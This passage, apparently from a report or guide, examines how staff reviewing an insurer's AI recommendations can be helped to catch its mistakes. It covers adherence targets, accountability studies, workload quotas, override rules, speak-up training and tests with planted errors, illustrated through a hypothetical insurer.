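The 95 percent target allows each reviewer three overrides in a day's 60 cases, but the model makes about five mistakes in those cases. A reviewer who spotted every mistake would still have to let about two through to meet the target. Lowering the target to 90 percent would allow six overrides, but staff would still think the firm wants agreement. The insurer should drop the target from appraisals. It can keep tracking the whole team's agreement rate, since a sudden fall may mean something has gone wrong with the model's data.

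The organisation then has to decide what to judge reviewers on. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, tested two options by asking people to make predictions from several imperfect clues. Participants who had to answer for how they decided tended to stick too closely to the rules, while those who had to answer for their outcomes tended to stray too far from them. Group norms could reduce both problems.

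A firm that wants fewer unthinking agreements might therefore judge staff on outcomes, while one that worries about reckless overrides might judge them on process. Outcomes are hard to use in insurance, where nobody may ever learn that a refusal was wrong, and judging loan officers partly on defaults had mixed effects. The invented insurer chooses process. Each month a senior reviewer reads ten of each person's decisions, including both agreements and overrides, and checks whether the reasons fit the evidence in the file. If reviewers came to treat following the model as good process, they would in effect restore the adherence target. Low marks that fall mostly on overrides would be a sign of this.

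Telling reviewers they are responsible may not help. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues found that people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance showed less automation bias in a simulated cockpit. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots, it made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more, but they may already have been more conscientious.

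Other results are just as mixed. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was 60 or 80 percent reliable. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students the researchers had made accountable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which stressing that the final decision was the participant's own did not help, but showing ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did. More direct evidence may come from *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), a registered experiment on accountability for AI errors due to run until December 2027. For now, the insurer would probably gain more from showing reviewers each patient's diagnosis, mobility and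 help at home beside the model's score than from reminding them of their responsibility.

### Time for doubtful cases

A reviewer who handles 60 cases in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If one case in ten is doubtful and needs 30 minutes, those six cases take three hours, leaving about five and a half minutes for each of the other 54. If breaks and meetings take an hour, that falls to less than four and a half minutes.

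To find out whether that is enough, the manager times a few reviewers for a week without a quota. Suppose they need eight minutes for a routine case. The team's 600 daily cases then require 102 hours of work, and ten reviewers have 80.

| Change | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Lower the quota | 47 cases for each reviewer, with 130 a day left over |
| Hire more reviewers | 3 more people |
| Send doubtful cases to specialists | 9 reviewers for routine cases and 4 specialists |
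| Take routine cases out of human review | About 165 fewer cases a day |

Using specialists takes as many people as hiring reviewers, but nobody falls behind because of a hard case. The staffing figure is slightly too low, because a reviewer has to read part of a file before she can doubt it. If she spends five minutes on each case she passes to a specialist, the team needs another five hours a day. Taking cases out of review is cheapest, but it suits only decisions where a mistake does little harm, such as small approvals. The insurer could not use it for refusals that the law requires a clinician to review.

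If the insurer makes none of these changes, reviewers will have to save time somewhere, probably on the cases that nobody checks.

The insurer also has to change how it counts cases. Under a plain quota, a reviewer who spends 30 minutes on a doubtful file instead of eight loses the time for almost three routine ones. Counting the doubtful file as 3.75 cases removes that penalty. Some reviewers may then label easy files as doubtful, so the manager should check a sample if the share of files marked doubtful climbs from 10 to 25 percent with no change in the patients or the model.

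A weekly quota is also fairer than a daily one. If doubtful cases arrive at random, a reviewer will get nine or more on about one day in seven, which leaves her roughly four minutes for each of the other cases. The commentary site Tech Policy Press recommends checking whether a task allows realistic scrutiny under time pressure. Comparing overrides by time of day is a simple way to do this. If overrides almost stop after three o'clock, reviewers are probably running out of time, since the model is unlikely to be more accurate every afternoon.

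### The case for limiting overrides

A firm whose model outperforms its staff has good reason to restrict overrides. BrainFacts describes a study in which an AI's help raised 40 clinicians' accuracy in detecting knee ligament tears on scans from 87.2 to 96.4 percent. Almost half of their remaining mistakes came from automation bias, but avoiding all of those would have added less than two percentage points, compared with the nine gained with the AI.

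In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka found a similar pattern among 80 students in a flight simulation. Those with an automated aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without one. But the aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students using it followed almost four of them on average, even though they knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right.

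Limits on overrides can also protect customers and patients. Two patients with the same needs should get the same decision, and staff who are free to override recommendations can favour people they know.

The strength of this argument depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose the hypothetical reviewers override half of the model's wrong recommendations and 3 percent of its right ones. In a variation, a second reviewer checks each override, approving 80 percent of the correct overrides and blocking 80 percent of the mistaken ones. The table shows how many more or fewer right decisions the team would make over ten working days, or 6,000 cases, than if it always followed the model.

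| Rule | Model wrong in 8% of cases | Model wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers override alone | +74 | −116 |
| A second reviewer confirms each override | +159 | +13 |

The same reviewers improve on the poorer model's results but worsen the better model's, so an insurer that upgrades its model should reconsider its override rules even if its staff are as skilled as before. Second review does better in both columns, but it takes staff time. With the poorer model, the reviewers would propose about 41 overrides a day, and at 15 minutes each the second readings would take about ten hours, more than one person's full day.

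Some firms might prefer to ration overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) analyses a caseworker who can make only a fixed number of overrides in a period. If most overrides bring a small benefit but a few bring a very large one, such as preventing a housing emergency, the best strategy is to save overrides for exceptional cases. Suppose nine in ten chances to override are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 50. The next chance is worth 5.9 on average, so a caseworker with one override left should not use it on a case worth 1.

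The paper also examines data from homelessness services. When places opened up in a programme, caseworkers shifted their overrides towards it. Each of these overrides used up a scarce place, so some rationing was unavoidable. An insurer has no such limit on correcting wrong refusals, and a fixed cap on overrides would work much like its old adherence target. A reviewer who had used all her overrides by Thursday would have to let through any errors she noticed on Friday.

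| Arrangement | Where it fits | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff override alone and give a reason | Urgent cases, or where following a wrong recommendation does most harm | Everyone gives the same reason |
| A second reviewer confirms the override | Accurate models and decisions that can wait | The second reviewer confirms everything |
| Staff escalate freely but can't override | New staff, or decisions that are hard to reverse | Seniors nearly always side with the model, or answer too late |
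| Staff have a limited number of overrides | Scarce places or beds | Staff run out before the period ends |

To avoid penalizing an employee for escalating a case, the insurer has to allow for the time it takes when setting her targets, and must not lower her score if the senior reviewer sides with the model.

The rules can also depend on how staff want to change the recommendation. A wrong refusal could leave a patient without care, while a wrong approval costs the insurer some money. The invented insurer therefore requires a second review when a reviewer wants to change an approval to a refusal, but not when they want to change a refusal to an approval. Hospitals can do something similar. A nurse who sees a dialysis catheter needs the power to hold back fluids at once, but she can wait for a doctor to order a different treatment.

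Critics of limits on overrides can fairly argue that a model with better average results may still be wrong about the patient a reviewer has just telephoned. A firm that restricts overrides should still let staff record their disagreement, so that it can check whether the restriction remains justified.

### What training and leaders can change

Hospitals have often trained staff to speak up, with uneven results. Such training is tempting because it lets a firm keep its targets. In *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, O’Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) reviewed 14 attempts to improve psychological safety or speaking up in health care. Some worked and others didn't, and few researchers used objective measures. In *Interventions promoting employee “speaking-up” within healthcare workplaces*, Jones, Blake and colleagues (2021) covered 34 studies and found most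 of them inconclusive. The vast majority measured what staff thought, or what they did in a classroom or simulation, rather than whether they spoke up at work.

Training can improve staff's attitudes to speaking up without changing their behaviour. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe a course in which interns watched senior doctors talk about their own early struggles to speak up. Interns surveyed after the course felt more positive about challenging seniors than those surveyed before it, but they did no better in exercises that tested whether they would speak up.

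| Intervention | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of senior doctors, for interns | Attitudes | More positive about speaking up to seniors |
| The same videos | Behaviour in test exercises | No significant improvement |
| Managers' meetings with staff about their personal needs | Psychological safety, by survey | Up by 2 percent |
| 50-minute workshop for anaesthesiologists | Behaviour in a simulation | No significant improvement |
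| Teamwork training for newborn resuscitation | Behaviour in a simulation | More questions and assertive statements |
| Surgeon who invites questions, compared with one who discourages them | Behaviour in a simulation | 82 percent spoke up, compared with 30 percent |

Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2016) tested a workshop on speaking up in a randomised experiment, reported in *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*. They trained 35 practising anaesthesiologists before a simulated emergency and 36 others after it. The groups did not differ significantly in how they spoke up in any of three situations that called for an objection. Participants said that they held back because of uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and the reaction they expected, none of which a short course can remove.

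Longer or more specific training may do better. Jones and colleagues cite a study in which assertiveness training made nurses and junior doctors more likely to speak up than general teamwork training did. The situation also affects whether people with the same training speak up. In *Development and Evaluation of a “Speak-Up” Program for Patient Safety*, 28 nursing students practised in virtual reality, and 23 of them said nothing in one of the easier scenarios, compared with only 7 in a harder one.

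The largest effect in the table came from what the person in charge said. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), 55 medical students helped with a simulated operation. The surgeon told a randomly chosen half that their opinions were important, and told the others to do as he said and save questions for next time. He then gave both groups a wrong instruction to cut. Of the students he had encouraged, 23 of 28 questioned it and did not cut, compared with 8 of 27 in the other group. The true difference could plausibly be from about 30 to 75 percentage points. The experiment had no neutral surgeon, so it can't separate the effect of encouraging students from the effect of discouraging them. The students also had less at stake than a reviewer who sees her manager every day, because they met the surgeon only once.

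Evidence from a real company points the same way but is much more modest. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2025) describes a randomised trial at a pharmaceutical company. Some managers received an email and a one-page guide encouraging regular one-to-one meetings about each employee's needs and aspirations, while others received a version about obstacles to the employee's work. Fernandez Castro reports that the trial covered 544 teams and 4,349 employees over six weeks, and that meetings about personal needs raised psychological safety by 2 percent, or 14 percent of a standard deviation. They helped most in teams that had felt least safe. Meetings about work had about half that effect, which was not statistically significant.

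Sending an email takes almost no time or money, so even a small gain could be worthwhile. But the trial measured how safe employees said they felt, and a reviewer who feels slightly safer may still follow the model's recommendation if she has only five minutes for each file.

Leaders can also undo a good procedure. Jones and colleagues describe a forum where health workers could raise concerns safely. It failed at 7 of 25 sites, each time because a key leader, usually a doctor or practice manager, kept control of the agenda or shut down criticism.

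The invented insurer therefore starts with the team leader. At each weekly meeting she asks for a case in which someone thinks the model was wrong, and she hears the reasons before giving her own view. The model makes nearly 50 mistakes a day, so if nobody offers a case for a month, staff don't yet believe that she wants to hear disagreement.

### Testing the new rules

The insurer can test whether the changes work by planting wrong recommendations in the ordinary queue. Five reviewers, chosen at random, move to the new rules while the other five keep the old ones, and after six weeks the groups swap. Without the swap, one unusually sharp reviewer could account for the whole difference between two groups this small.

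Suppose the new rules raise the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch from 30 to 50 percent, and the share of right ones they override from 1 to 3 percent. With 48 wrong recommendations among the team's 600 daily cases, reviewers would catch about 10 more errors a day and create about 11 new ones. The change would be worthwhile only if the errors they catch, such as wrong refusals, are more harmful than the ones they create.

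The planted errors should include some that are too harsh and some that are too lenient. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22 percent further from the objective rating if the score was labelled as an AI's than if it was labelled as a person's. The label had no such effect when the score was too lenient. If the same were true of insurance, a test that used only wrong approvals would not show whether staff correct wrong denials, which do patients the most harm.

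Some tests should also cover problems that the model fails to flag, because reviewers who wait for a warning may stop looking for trouble themselves. In Skitka's simulation, students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to flag, compared with 0.2 for students without an aid.

If the test fails, redesigning the screen could mislead the insurer by changing its override rate without making its reviewers any better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. In an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, richer displays of the AI's advice changed how often people followed it when it was right, but made no detectable difference when it was wrong.

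### Answering staff and asking them early

Staff need to hear what happened after they objected. Each month, the insurer tells its reviewers how many overrides second reviewers confirmed, which faults staff reported and what it did about each one. It publishes test results for the team but not for individuals. It also answers each report individually by a set deadline. If reports arrive steadily for two months and then stop, the most likely explanation is that the answers disappointed staff.

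Making it easier to escalate concerns may also help, but it won't persuade everyone to speak up. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* describes a hospital project that simplified how nursing staff raise safety concerns. The new route seemed effective in a survey, though the staff who chose to answer may have been the most enthusiastic. According to the paper, some frontline staff may hesitate to come forward even in hospitals that firmly oppose retaliation.

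Objections are easiest to act on before the firm has bought the model. At UC Davis Health, Melissa Beebe's union contract entitled her to a formal discussion before the BioButton, a wearable sensor, was introduced on her cancer ward. Nurses asked how well it would work on different body types and how quickly they would have to respond to its alerts. Beebe told Scientific American that leaders had few clear answers and that nurses who asked questions came across as resistant to technology. Once the device was in use, she found its alerts vague and often followed them up without finding a problem.

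Beebe and the hospital explain the end of the trial differently. She says the hospital found that nurses were noticing trouble much faster than the device in the patients it should have helped. The hospital says only that the device had no clear advantage over its existing monitors. Both accounts could be true, since an alert adds nothing if a nurse has already noticed the problem.

The hospital could have made the nurses' early questions more useful by turning them into a test. Before the pilot, nurses and managers could have agreed to record who first noticed each serious deterioration and how many alerts led to no action, and agreed what result would end the trial. The invented insurer runs this kind of test when a vendor offers it a new model. Two reviewers help choose the test cases, and the insurer agrees in advance not to buy the model if it does worse than the current one on patients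 who live alone.

Some firms now use AI to collect employees' concerns. This could help with faulty models, because software might detect that twenty reviewers have described the same problem in different words. In *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance*, a research proposal accepted for an October 2026 conference, Tamme and Levin (2026) argue that listening to staff has two benefits that AI could separate. Firms learn about problems they can fix, and employees feel heard. AI might improve the first by finding patterns across many comments, but weaken the second if employees find it impersonal or suspect surveillance.

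This is still theory. Tamme and Levin plan to randomly assign about 2,000 consultants at one firm to a weekly conversation with an AI agent, listening led by people, or no organised listening, but they report no results yet. Their main outcome will be consultants' performance ratings, so even a positive result would not show whether staff report more faults in a model. A form may also collect little information. About 60 percent of employees responded to the firm's current survey in 2025, and only about 19 percent of the surveys in a one-month sample contained a written comment.

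Until there are results, an insurer could let software group written reports by topic while a person reads and answers them. The insurer should also keep the reports out of appraisals, because a reviewer who suspects the software is assessing her has good reason not to report anything.
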